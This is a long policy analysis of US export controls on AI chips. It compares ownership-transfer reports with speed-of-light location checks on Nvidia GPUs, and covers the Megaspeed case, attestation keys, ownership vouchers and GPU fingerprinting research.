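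The software can also produce an inventory signed by Nvidia, which Nvidia recommends on its *Reports* page for audits and regulatory compliance. An auditor can use the signature to confirm that the list came from Nvidia and hasn't been changed, but the signature would still be valid if the customer had entered the wrong country. In November 2026, Nvidia promised to let the Commerce Department audit some overseas cloud providers through this software. Those audits would be much more useful if a timing check supports the location entries; if customers supply the entries, the audits are closer to transfer reports.

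### Landmarks and costs

A landmark can be an ordinary server with a fast connection, preferably inside a major data centre so that its messages take few detours. Landmarks need to be closest together near China and other restricted countries. IAPS thinks several landmarks would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, while in East Asia and parts of South-East Asia one landmark might cover only a single large city or its surrounding region.

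Cost estimates vary but are all low. IAPS first estimated that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumed at most a few dozen landmarks, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these server costs extremely tentative. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald gave higher estimates of under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. According to Transformer, that range is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

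Even $12.5 million is only a little more than the $10.8 million that Hao Global's 60 baseboards sold for. Renting existing cloud servers, as was done for the H100 prototype, might make the network cheaper. These estimates cover the equipment but not the people who would have to investigate every chip that failed a check. If close to half of honest chips failed checks that assume signals travel at the full speed of light, the investigations could easily cost more than the equipment.

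### Where the check can fail

A private fibre line can be much more direct, and so faster, than the public internet. This defeats any system that relies on typical internet delays, but not a bound based on the speed of light in fibre. A radio or laser link could beat the fibre bound, although IAPS thinks this would take a great deal of effort and that converting between fibre and the other link might use up the time saved. No link can beat a bound based on the full speed of light, so a verifier could use that bound wherever landmarks are close enough and use the fibre bound only for initial screening.

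Somebody could also tamper with a landmark. If one reply is enough to clear a chip, one landmark that reports false times can clear a chip that is in China. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 km. Requiring fast replies to two landmarks under separate control would make tampering harder, but it would also require more landmarks in the places where good sites are scarce. Avellar and Grunewald would have the chip makers run the landmarks, which would put Nvidia in charge of checking where its own products went.

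Other difficulties are more practical. Some data centres keep their most sensitive machines off the internet, and O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with extending the check to millions of chips.

The check also doesn't work until somebody installs the chip. Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips can't answer a landmark while they are in transit or in a warehouse, so a landmark can't detect a diversion on the way. Hao Global's 60 baseboards weren't running in any data centre on their way to Hong Kong, so landmarks in the United States and Singapore would have received no replies to time.

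## What each record shows that the other cannot

Someone who trusts location checks could argue that transfer reports will soon be redundant, adding only cost once chips can answer landmark servers. On this view, the controls exist to keep AI chips out of China, and a signed, timed reply is better evidence that a chip is outside China than a form its owner filled in.

Some supporters of location checks treat smuggling almost entirely as a matter of where chips are. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, CAIS Action Fund, describes it as a law that "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". Supporting location checks doesn't require this view, and CNAS wants both location checks and ownership-transfer reports.

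The controls depend on who the buyer is as well as where the chips are. If they concerned only location, the argument for dropping the ownership-transfer reports would be hard to rebut.

### Chinese companies outside China

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) is the clearest official statement on this. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China). The rule applies wherever the buyer itself is located. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) relays an analyst's example of such a buyer, a subsidiary in Malaysia of the Chinese technology company Tencent.

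The requirement began in November 2023, but exporters later had reason to doubt that it still applied. In January 2025, the Biden administration folded it into a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the scheme. When exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied, BIS said it did. Quartz (2026) quotes a BIS spokesperson saying that the guidance clarified existing requirements, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the best American chips may have been going to Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year. Tom's Hardware relays a claim of hundreds of thousands of chips, but NTD considers the number unclear.

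Location checks wouldn't have helped BIS count these chips. A chip that a Tencent subsidiary runs in Malaysia replies to the Singapore landmark as quickly as any other chip in the same building. If sellers had filed transfer reports naming each buyer's ultimate parent, and the buyers had told the truth, BIS could have counted the chips with a simple search. The number still matters because the guidance lets genuine data-centre operators keep using their chips only "until further notice".

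The buyer's identity matters even more since the November 2026 rule. Suppose three companies each want to install eight H100s in the same building in Johor. The seller needs a licence if the buyer's parent is Chinese or Malaysian, but only the monthly reports are required if it is American. All three servers would give the same replies to a landmark. The rule also covers data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, but neither record would show those rentals.

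Even a truthful form can leave the legal question open. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that BIS hasn't settled whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent company". If a Chinese and a Malaysian company each own half of a data centre in Johor, a form with space for only one parent could omit the Chinese owner. It would be safer to ask for every large shareholder and let BIS decide which ones count as parents.

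### Evidence of place

Attestation is generally better evidence of a chip's location than paper records. The main qualification is that somebody has to decide which locations to rule out. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Country Group D:5 includes Cambodia and Burma as well as China.

Cambodia is less than 1,000 km from Singapore, so a Singapore landmark would need a reply from Johor within about 6 milliseconds to rule out Cambodia, compared with 13 milliseconds to rule out China. The Johor firm's chips should still be able to reply in time. A data centre in Bangkok would have more trouble and would need its own landmark, because Bangkok is only about 200 km from the Cambodian border.

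CAIS Action Fund says the check is precise to about 50 miles (80 km). If the signal travels at the full speed of light, a bound that tight requires a reply within about half a millisecond, so the figure can only apply to chips near a landmark.

Location checks also depend on records. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there. Similarly, a fast reply to a landmark shows that a chip is within range, but BIS needs a declared site to know whether the chip should be there. Avellar and Grunewald also list a central registry, with each chip registered at a particular site, among the defences against owners who manipulate the timing.

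### Five events and their traces

The table shows what each record would contain after five events involving the server in Johor. It assumes that honest companies file when they should.

| Event | Transfer report | Location check |
|---|---|---|
| The Johor firm sells the server, and the buyer leaves it in the same rack | New owner | No change |
| The Johor firm keeps the server but ships it to Shenzhen | None, because the owner hasn't changed | Replies too slow to rule out China, or no replies |
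| The Johor firm sells the server to a company that moves it to Bangkok | New owner and new declared site | Slower replies to the Singapore landmark, but no sign of a sale |
| Another company takes over the Johor firm | None, because the Johor firm still owns the server | No change |
| Thieves steal the server | None, unless the owner also has to report losses | No replies, or slower ones if the thieves reconnect it far away |

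The takeover would change neither record. If a Chinese company bought the Johor firm, anyone selling the firm more chips would need a licence because of its new parent. But the firm would still be the registered owner of the eight chips it already had, and they would still be in Johor. Transfer reports would miss the takeover unless owners also had to report a change of parent or confirm their parent's name once a year. BIS could check the answers against company registers, although those don't always identify the people in control.

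If the Johor firm secretly sold the server to a buyer in Shenzhen, the records would look the same as if it had shipped the server there and kept it. BIS could tell from the slow or missing replies that something was wrong, but the registry would still list the Johor firm as the owner. Landmark measurements would look much the same after a theft. A prompt report of the loss would help to distinguish a victim from a smuggler, though a smuggler could also report a theft.

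### Who owns Megaspeed?

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, concerns ownership as well as location. C4ADS, citing Bloomberg and the New York Times, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in South-East Asia. It also found a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China.

Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) summarises Megaspeed's business filings, which show that a Singapore company called Swiftdata owns all of it. The two companies list the same two officers, both Singapore citizens. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. In 2024 its assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion.

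Swiftdata has existed only since October 2023, so Megaspeed's shares must have changed hands after that. The share transfer did not require any chip to move or any chip's registered owner to change. If Megaspeed already had chips, this was the takeover case in the table, and BIS would have received no transfer report for them.

The public record is also unclear about who ran Megaspeed. Khaleej Times, citing media reports, says Alice Huang's eight months as managing director ended in late 2023. But dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* describes her as chief executive when BIS agents interviewed her in June 2025. Megaspeed says she officially left that August, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A transfer report that listed only registered officers could have been accurate and still omitted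 her.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. With a registry, BIS could have looked up those sales itself, if the intermediaries had filed their reports. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

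The two departments confirmed the investigation on 16 November 2026. *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that they promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges against Megaspeed. A week later, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The Korea Times cites a Commerce official who said all six had some link to Megaspeed.

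Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) quotes the company's December 2025 statement that there had been "no evidence of any violations" involving illicit chip transfers, and reports that an internal Nvidia inquiry found no diversion. Singapore, which doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, is separately investigating possible breaches of its own laws.

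Location checks could largely settle whether Megaspeed's chips are in China. If the roughly 50,000 processors missing from Nvidia's count all replied quickly to landmarks in South-East Asia, there would be little reason to suspect that they are in China now. But the US government has also been investigating the company's ownership structure, according to ABP Live, and fast replies wouldn't show who owns it. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were headquartered in China, Megaspeed's suppliers would generally have needed licences since November 2023, even for chips that never left Malaysia.

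The legal test is narrower than the public suspicion because it refers to a parent company and its headquarters. Chinese ties among the people behind a Singaporean holding company might not be enough to meet it. To apply the test, BIS would need to know more about Megaspeed's owners than their nationality.

Transfer reports would be more useful than location verification for linking subsidiaries to Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing, either from Nvidia or through third parties. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship. Either way, a registry that recorded each buyer's parent company would have grouped the subsidiary's chips with Megaspeed's.

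### Could good filings be enough?

The opposite argument is that the government should concentrate on buyers rather than track chips. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, gives the example of a server in Singapore that could be running regional cloud services for an American company or could be part of a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. Hoefer would rather have Congress monitor who acquires advanced chips, how they use them and whether they are likely to divert them. He also wants better customer vetting and closer supervision of resellers.

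Hoefer is right about the Singapore server, and Megaspeed is a good example of his point. But his argument supports adding information about the buyer to location checks. It doesn't show that the checks are useless, because the buyer's paperwork is unlikely to reveal whether the server is in Singapore at all.

Hoefer's technical objections are weaker. In May 2025 he considered real-time tracking infeasible at scale, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already operates at scale, though perhaps without a timing check. He also objects that owners can easily route pings through proxy networks. That would defeat a check based on internet addresses, but not one based on timing, because a detour only adds delay.

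Filings have a more basic weakness, because the person with the most to hide may be the one who fills them out. The Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a defendant, Yuan, whose company was trying to recover GPUs that American authorities had detained. Prosecutors allege that he took part in several conversations about giving those authorities false information about the ultimate customer. Someone willing to do that would presumably put the same false information on a transfer report.

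Avellar and Grunewald compared paper and location checks when they rated the effectiveness of ten verification methods. They rated checks of export documents "low" and delay-based location verification "high". They considered how reliably each method would detect violations by three types of adversary:

- well-resourced organisations with links to a state;
- businesses that buy through shell companies or intermediaries;
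- companies set up mainly to broker sales to forbidden destinations.

A high rating means that all of these adversaries would find the method difficult to evade. A medium rating means that a sophisticated adversary can get around it, and a low rating means that a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it without help.

Avellar and Grunewald state that the ratings reflect their own judgment, not empirical testing. They accept that owners can evade delay-based verification, so a "high" rating doesn't mean the method is secure. Because Grunewald's institute, IAPS, had published a detailed proposal for location verification, the high rating for location verification isn't independent confirmation.

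The low rating applies to auditors who trace a random sample of chips through existing contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records, so it doesn't cover transfer reports either. Avellar and Grunewald support a chip registry but didn't rate one. A registry would probably deserve more than "low" if both sides confirmed each sale and the buyer had the chip sign a message, because a forged invoice wouldn't be enough to fake a sale. The registry would still be vulnerable to a buyer that lied about who owned the buyer's company.

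Both ratings come from the part of the study on where chips are. In the part on who buys them, Avellar and Grunewald rated deeper customer checks and independent audits of those checks "medium", and rated no method "high". A Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia could pass a "high"-rated location check with every chip it owned. The ratings support the view that location checks are better than paperwork at showing where chips are, but they aren't a reason to stop checking who owns the chips.

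Good filings might make attestation unnecessary if inspectors checked them often enough. Avellar and Grunewald give "high" ratings to on-site inspections and to random requests for owners to send in a chip. But these methods need staff, and BIS has few. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, more than twice the budget CNAS reported in 2025. Avellar and Grunewald think even this wouldn't fully close the gap. They would use delay-based checks continuously, back them up with periodic video inspections, and send inspectors only for high-risk exports or when something looked wrong.

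### The cost of keeping both

Chipmakers have objected mainly to location checks. Transformer reports that Nvidia worried about losing overseas customers' trust, and market share with it. In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association complained to Congress about "burdensome" tracking requirements and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. If foreign governments distrusted American chips, some might buy from Huawei instead, although Transformer judged Huawei's chips to be far behind in quality and scale.

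CAIS Action Fund replies that verification would help American exports, because without it Washington has to either block sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. The November 2026 rule gives this argument some support, since BIS required licences for five entire countries because of the risk of diversion. But BIS exempted American-owned buyers in those countries on the basis of their parent company and a monthly report, without requiring a location check.

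A transfer report requires no new software on the chip, so it shouldn't raise fears of hacking or a kill switch. But resellers would have to disclose their customers to a foreign government, and someone would have to keep accurate records of the serial numbers. Adding serial numbers to the monthly reports already required for some sales would be a modest extra burden. Requiring every foreign reseller to report transfers would be a much larger one.

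There is also a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. CAIS Action Fund says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That might reassure customers who don't want the US government to track their equipment. But if Nvidia has the replies and BIS has the declared sites, neither can compare the two records until one shares its data.

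## Tying an ownership filing to one particular chip

Suppose the Johor firm's transfer report lists eight serial numbers, and eight chips in Johor send signed replies to the Singapore landmark. BIS can't conclude much from this unless it knows the numbers and signatures belong to the same eight chips. Otherwise the firm could ship the server to Shenzhen and have eight other H100s in Johor answer the challenges.

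### Chip, board or server

The two records also have to refer to the same level of equipment. IAPS's proposal for location verification uses "asset" to mean a chip, a graphics card or a whole server. The Johor server contains a baseboard that carries eight H100s, so a number on the server's case doesn't identify the chips. A registry could record which chips are on which board and in which server, much as medicine tracking links packs to cartons, but owners would have to report every swap.

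The table lists four kinds of identifier, from the weakest to the one that should be hardest to copy, which is also the least tested.

| Identifier | What it belongs to | After a repair or replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-number sticker | The board or case it is stuck to | Stays with the old part, unless somebody moves it |
| Electronically readable number | The chip or board that stores it | A new part has a new number |
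| Secret key with a manufacturer's certificate | The chip, in an H100 | Survives a change of board or server, but a new chip has a new key |
| Fingerprint from manufacturing variation | The silicon itself | A new chip needs a new fingerprint, and a repair might alter an old one |

Stickers are easy to copy, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly used them on replica servers. They are still useful in a warehouse, where nobody can switch on a boxed server to get better proof of its identity.

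Software can collect unique electronic identification numbers from thousands of running chips without a site visit. Alpay and Alpay, for example, recorded them for most of the GPUs they rented. But the numbers aren't secret, and the computer that reports them belongs to the chips' owner. An owner who had once seen a chip's number could alter the software on a computer in Johor to report that number, even though the chip is now in Shenzhen.

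### A key inside the chip

A secret key can tie an ownership filing to one particular chip because the chip can prove that it has the key without revealing it. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, Nvidia burns a unique key into the fuses of every H100 during production. Nvidia also issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

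The location of the key determines what a registry tracks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes circuitry on the chip that checks the key and the firmware. In the previous generation, which included the A100, a separate microcontroller checked the firmware (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). A registry that relied on an identity stored in a separate component like that would be tracking the board. Nvidia's switch trays, which hold networking hardware, work this way, with the key in a security chip that identifies the tray.

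Repairs can complicate attestation even when the key is on the chip. Nvidia can fix some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel. This changes the measurements that attestation checks, so a genuine chip may fail. Nvidia says these failures aren't a security vulnerability. The chip presumably keeps its key, so if the signature is valid but the measurements are unexpected, a registry should treat the chip as known and seek an explanation for the mismatch. Nvidia could provide one by reporting its repairs.

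Replacements are more open to abuse, because an owner could claim that a smuggled chip had failed and gone back to the manufacturer. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year. The registry should retire a key only when the manufacturer confirms that it has the chip, and should register the replacement as a new chip with the same owner.

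### Enrolment at the factory

A serial number is easiest to link to a key before the chip leaves the factory. The manufacturer would send the registry the chip's model, serial number, public key and certificate. A server builder would later add the board and case numbers. From then on, an ownership report listing the serial number and a reply signed with the chip's key would both lead to the same registry entry.

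Nvidia already runs a public web service that supplies certificates for attestation. For its switch trays, a central authority issues a certificate to each manufacturing facility, which then certifies the devices it makes. If a registry worked similarly and somebody stole one facility's signing key, the authority could reject new certificates from that facility without distrusting every other chip.

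H100s already in use have keys too, so their owners could enrol them remotely. The certificate would show that each chip was genuine, but the authority would need old sales records to establish who had bought it. Smugglers wouldn't enrol theirs, but Nvidia could compare the enrolled keys with all the keys it had issued and give BIS a list of unenrolled chips to look for. Many of these would probably belong to honest owners who hadn't enrolled them yet.

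### A sale with signatures

Suppose the cloud company in Kuala Lumpur and the firm in Johor have each registered a public key of their own, and the authority has checked their identities. The sale of the server could then go as follows:

1. The cloud company signs a handover notice that lists the eight chips, the Johor firm's public key, the date and the new address.
2. The Johor firm signs the notice to accept the chips.
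3. When the firm has installed the server, the authority sends each chip a new random number. The chip signs the number together with a reference to the notice.
4. The authority checks all ten signatures, confirms that the cloud company was the registered owner and updates the registry.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* page shows that its attestation results already include a random number of this kind, so step 3 needs little new technology for chips that support attestation. If only seven of the eight chips reply, the authority can leave the eighth in the cloud company's name and ask both companies where it is.

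The reference to the notice prevents anyone from using the reply for a different sale. But the reply doesn't prove that the chips are in the firm's building. The cloud company could keep the server and forward the replies over the internet, and a timing check wouldn't reveal this if the two companies were in the same city.

### Ownership vouchers

Step 3 doesn't work for a reseller that never opens the boxes. FIDO Device Onboard, a standard from an industry group called the FIDO Alliance, includes a way to sign over equipment that is switched off. It was developed to let internet-connected devices find and trust their new owners' computers, but the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard PS v2.0* (2026) says it is also useful for other kinds of device.

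At the factory, the manufacturer creates a digital document called an ownership voucher and stores a hash, or short digest, of its own public key in the device. When the manufacturer sells the device, it adds the buyer's public key to the voucher and signs the addition. Each buyer can do the same for the next without opening the box. When the last buyer switches the device on, the device checks the whole chain of signatures back to the manufacturer's key. The buyer must also sign a fresh challenge to prove it holds the last key in the chain.

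A chip registry could use a similar chain for boxed servers. The reseller in Penang would sign the server over to the data centre in Bangkok, and the chips would answer their challenges once they were running. But every company in the chain would need the right software. FIDO Device Onboard's *Manufacturer Guide* says that manufacturers' supply-chain partners must match each device in stock with its voucher and extend the voucher at resale. Large distributors could probably manage this, but the many small resellers below them might not bother unless their customers insisted.

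Customers for a FIDO device have a good reason to insist on a valid voucher, because without one the device won't accept them as its owner through the standard. An H100, by contrast, will run for anyone who installs it. Regulators could ask Nvidia to change that, but a chip that wouldn't run without proof of ownership would have something close to the kill switch that Nvidia has promised customers its chips don't have.

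The standard also has different aims from an export registry. The seller needs the buyer's public key to extend a voucher, but the buyer doesn't have to sign anything at that stage, so the voucher alone doesn't show that the buyer accepted the device. No central authority has to record the sale. The keys in the voucher carry no names, and the FIDO Alliance expects companies to change their keys from time to time to make it harder for outsiders to track devices from the factory to their users. After a successful handover, the device gets a new identification number and doesn't keep the old one. Its attestation key stays the same, so a registry should record that key.

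*Secure Ownership Management and Transfer of Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2024) proposes a scheme for household devices that is closer to what an export authority would need. The seller of a used device proves ownership to the manufacturer and authorises a transfer, which the manufacturer completes only when the buyer provides the matching data. The buyer therefore has to take part, and the manufacturer has a record of the sale.

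### What the signatures prove

A valid signature on a handover notice proves that somebody with the cloud company's key signed it. That is better evidence than a name typed on a form, but the signer might be a dishonest employee or a thief who stole the key. The signature also doesn't prove that the cloud company had the legal right to sell the server. It might be leased, or a bank might have a claim on it. The FIDO standard warns that its "Owner" may not be the legal owner.

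A signature also doesn't show who controls a company. A Chinese buyer that took over the Johor firm would get its key and could sign future notices just as the old owners did.

The old owner can't always sign a transfer, because a shell company's key may disappear when the company dissolves, and an honest firm can lose its key in a computer failure. For a lost key, the FIDO Alliance allows the device to be reset with new credentials, as at the factory. *Ownership Transfer*, from the open-source security chip design OpenTitan, requires either the current owner or the chip's creator to endorse the new owner's keys. An export registry could similarly let Nvidia or BIS move a chip to a new owner without the old owner's signature. The registry should probably also require a court order or a liquidator's statement, because a thief could claim to have lost a key.

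### When the key isn't enough

All of this assumes that each key exists in only one chip. Somebody with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its attestation key. That key is part of Nvidia's confidential-computing features, which protect data while a chip is using it, and Nvidia didn't design these features to withstand advanced physical attacks, as Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Nvidia's own location software depends on the same features, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*.

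A cheap computer in Johor with a copy of an H100's key could answer the landmark while the real chip was in Shenzhen. Its reply would be fast and validly signed.

A chip's physical fingerprint could expose the decoy. No two chips are exactly alike, and small differences in the silicon affect the timing of their operations. The chip doesn't store these differences as a number that someone could read out and copy, so the decoy would have to imitate the chip's behaviour.

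### Twenty-four H200s

Tee and Happel presented their method at a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their program makes a GPU's many processing units race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter. The values each unit reads depend on when it reaches the counter, and the pattern of these values differs from chip to chip, so it serves as the chip's fingerprint.

If a chip always produced the same fingerprint, its owner could record it once and keep resending it. So the program also takes a random number, called a seed, which determines which threads race and how long each one waits. A different seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. Before a chip was sold, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. The verifier would later pick one of those seeds that it hadn't used before and have the chip run the program with it.

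Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each chip for each of two seeds, 480 runs in total. They treated eight of every ten runs as the registered fingerprints and tried to match the other two. The closest registered fingerprint came from the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they ran the test twice and used the better match, they identified every chip correctly. In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

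These results are good for chips of the same model, which are the hardest to tell apart, but the sample was small. The 95% confidence interval for the perfect score goes down to 98.5%, and an error rate of 1.5% would mean 1,500 mistakes in one check of 100,000 chips. A larger registry would also contain more chips with similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel expect it to need more runs per chip to stay accurate.

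The test was also easier than a real check because every chip tested was registered. The program matched each fingerprint to the closest of 24 registered chips, so it would have matched a decoy to one of them too. A real verifier would have to set a limit on how far a fingerprint can differ from the registered one. Fingerprints from the same chip occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit would reject some genuine chips and a loose one might accept a decoy.

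Nobody yet knows whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same over years of use. Tee and Happel list transport, power cycling and temperature changes among the conditions that still need testing. A server moved from Kuala Lumpur to Johor would go through all three. If the fingerprints of its eight chips changed on the way, the registry would show eight missing chips and eight unregistered ones.

The biggest difficulty for location checks is that each run of the fingerprint program takes about 2.9 seconds, while a round trip from Singapore to Shenzhen takes only about 26 milliseconds in straight fibre. An owner who could make the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might do this by overclocking the chip or improving the code, but they don't report how much the running time varies. A fingerprint can't replace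 the key in a timing check for Johor unless it is much faster or owners can't speed it up.

If a chip proves its identity and its location in separate checks, two different devices can pass them. The real chip could pass a slow fingerprint check from Shenzhen, and a decoy with a copy of its key could then pass a fast location check from Johor.

Fingerprints might be useful sooner for inspections, where it wouldn't matter whether a result took 3 milliseconds or 3 seconds. An inspector standing next to the server could run the program on each chip and compare the results with the registry. A match would make the inspector more confident that the chip in the rack was the one enrolled at the factory, not another chip with a copied key.

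Enrolling a chip for five years of weekly checks would require 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, the manufacturer would have to run the program on each chip for about an hour and 40 minutes before selling it. For chips that have already left the factory, the authority would have to take the first fingerprint in the field and trust that it had the right chip.

### A map of delays

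Alpay and Alpay instead wanted to help customers check the GPUs they rent. The customer runs a program that measures how long each processing unit takes to read from different parts of the chip's memory. The resulting map of delays is the fingerprint. They tried the method on five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200 and two workstation or gaming models, the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000.

The RTX 5090's map was very stable over six hours at full load. Across 358 snapshots, the correlation with the first never fell below 0.9997. This is encouraging because a check shouldn't fail whenever a data centre is busy, but six hours is too short to show whether the map stays stable over a chip's life.

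Alpay and Alpay also report 100% accuracy in telling two chips apart. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 are different products, with 170 and 188 processing units. An export registry would have to tell one H100 from another. Alpay and Alpay didn't test this and rely on earlier research for it.

The results were more convincing for a simpler question, whether a chip is the model its label claims. The program found an undivided memory system in the V100, two halves of 66 processing units each in the H200, and two halves of 74 in the B200. An inspector could use this to catch someone who had replaced an expensive new chip with an old one.

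Another weakness for export controls is that the GPU's owner would run the program, whereas in Alpay and Alpay's setup a customer who distrusts the owner runs it. The map is useful because it hardly changes, but that also means an owner could presumably save a copy before shipping the chip to Shenzhen and send it whenever BIS asked. Tee and Happel's seeds are meant to prevent this. Repairs could also cause problems, since switching off a memory channel might change the map, but neither experiment tested repaired chips.

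### Who should keep the list

Nvidia is the obvious choice to keep the list of chips and keys, because it makes both. It is less suited to recording the names of every later owner, because resellers would have to tell their supplier who their customers were, and Nvidia would be responsible for a record that might embarrass it. BIS needs the names to enforce the law, but a leak of its list would be valuable to competitors as well as spies, because the number of chips a company has roughly indicates the size of the models it can train.

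The authority could reduce the risk by separating the names from the keys. Buyers could look up a chip and see that the seller's key was the current one, without learning who had owned the chip before. BIS would keep the list of names and look up a name when it had a reason. The FIDO standard allows something like this, since a separate private record could link the keys in a voucher to companies. O'Gara and colleagues want rules on who can see such information and how it may be used, because governments could otherwise use the mechanisms for surveillance.

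The authority could safely publish public keys, but it would have to keep the list of seeds and fingerprints secret, even from the chips' owners. Anyone who obtained the list could program a decoy to give the right answers.

A permanent identifier also lets others track a chip for purposes unrelated to export controls. The FIDO Alliance warns that anyone who sees a device's attestation key twice can link the two occasions, and its standard uses separate keys for handovers and everyday work. A chip registry could do the same by giving each chip a key used only for transfers and location checks.

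That wouldn't help with fingerprints, because an owner can't change the silicon. Alpay and Alpay's program needs no special access, so a customer who rented a GPU for an hour could recognise it months later in another company's data centre. Websites can already identify ordinary computers in a similar way. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2026) identify devices by their GPUs through a web browser and note that companies use browser fingerprints to track people.

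## Comparing declared sites with attested locations

Once BIS can match a transfer report and a signed reply to the same chip, it can compare the two, which is called reconciliation. This reduces two long lists to a short list of chips that somebody should ask about.

### The procedure

For each chip, the comparison has four steps:

1. Join the records. The key behind each signed reply leads to the chip's registry entry.
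2. Align the dates. The right site to compare is the one on file for the day of the reply, which may not be the one on file today.
3. Test the declared site. The authority works out whether the chip could have been there, given how quickly it replied.
4. Sort the result, so that investigators know which chips to look at first.

Step 3 uses the speed-of-light bound. For every landmark that received a reply, the declared site must lie within the maximum distance that the chip's fastest reply allows.

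Suppose one of the Johor firm's chips replies to a landmark in Bangkok within 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km of Bangkok, so it can't be in Johor, which is about 1,400 km away. Any reply to that landmark in less than about 9.3 milliseconds would also rule out Johor.

A declared site can pass this test even if the chip is elsewhere, because a slow reply is consistent with almost any location on Earth. So the authority also has to check whether the area allowed by the timing includes any part of a restricted country. Occasionally, there may be no location that fits all the measurements. If a chip seems to be within 300 km of both Singapore and Bangkok on the same afternoon, either one of the landmarks is wrong or two devices have the same key.

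### A fleet of 10,000 chips

Suppose a registry lists 10,000 chips (an invented figure) at data centres across South-East Asia, and landmarks challenge all of them in the same week.

| Result | Chips | What the replies show |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 9,340 | The chip could be at its declared site and couldn't be in a restricted country |
| Too wide to decide | 200 | The chip could be at its declared site or in a restricted country |
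| Near another landmark | 60 | The chip can't be at its declared site |
| Silent | 400 | Nothing, because no valid reply arrived |
| Undeclared | 40 | A genuine chip is running at one of the data centres, but nobody has declared it |

The first four rows add up to 10,000 chips, not counting the 40 undeclared ones. The 400 silent chips are a harder problem because a chip can stop responding for many reasons.

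The authority wouldn't need to open a separate case for each chip. IAPS expects regulators to monitor groups of chips with the same buyer or shipper. At eight chips per server, the 200 undecided chips might be 25 servers in three or four data centres.

Most of the 9,340 consistent chips are presumably where their owners say they are. Some could still be in a different building nearby, and a few could be decoys with copied keys. The data would not distinguish these chips from the rest, so the authority can only check this group at random. IAPS also suggests following up when a chip's usual reply time suddenly changes, although a data centre's new internet connection could have the same effect.

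The 200 undecided chips may just have poor connections, or be in a place like Hanoi, which is so close to the border that even with a good connection the reply time can't rule out China. But chips that had been moved to China would also reply slowly. The easiest next step is to repeat the challenges at quiet times of day and keep the fastest reply. If that doesn't help, the authority can compare the chips with others in the same building. If one server replies in 2 milliseconds and the server supposedly in the next rack takes 40, the building's internet connection probably isn't the cause of the delay.

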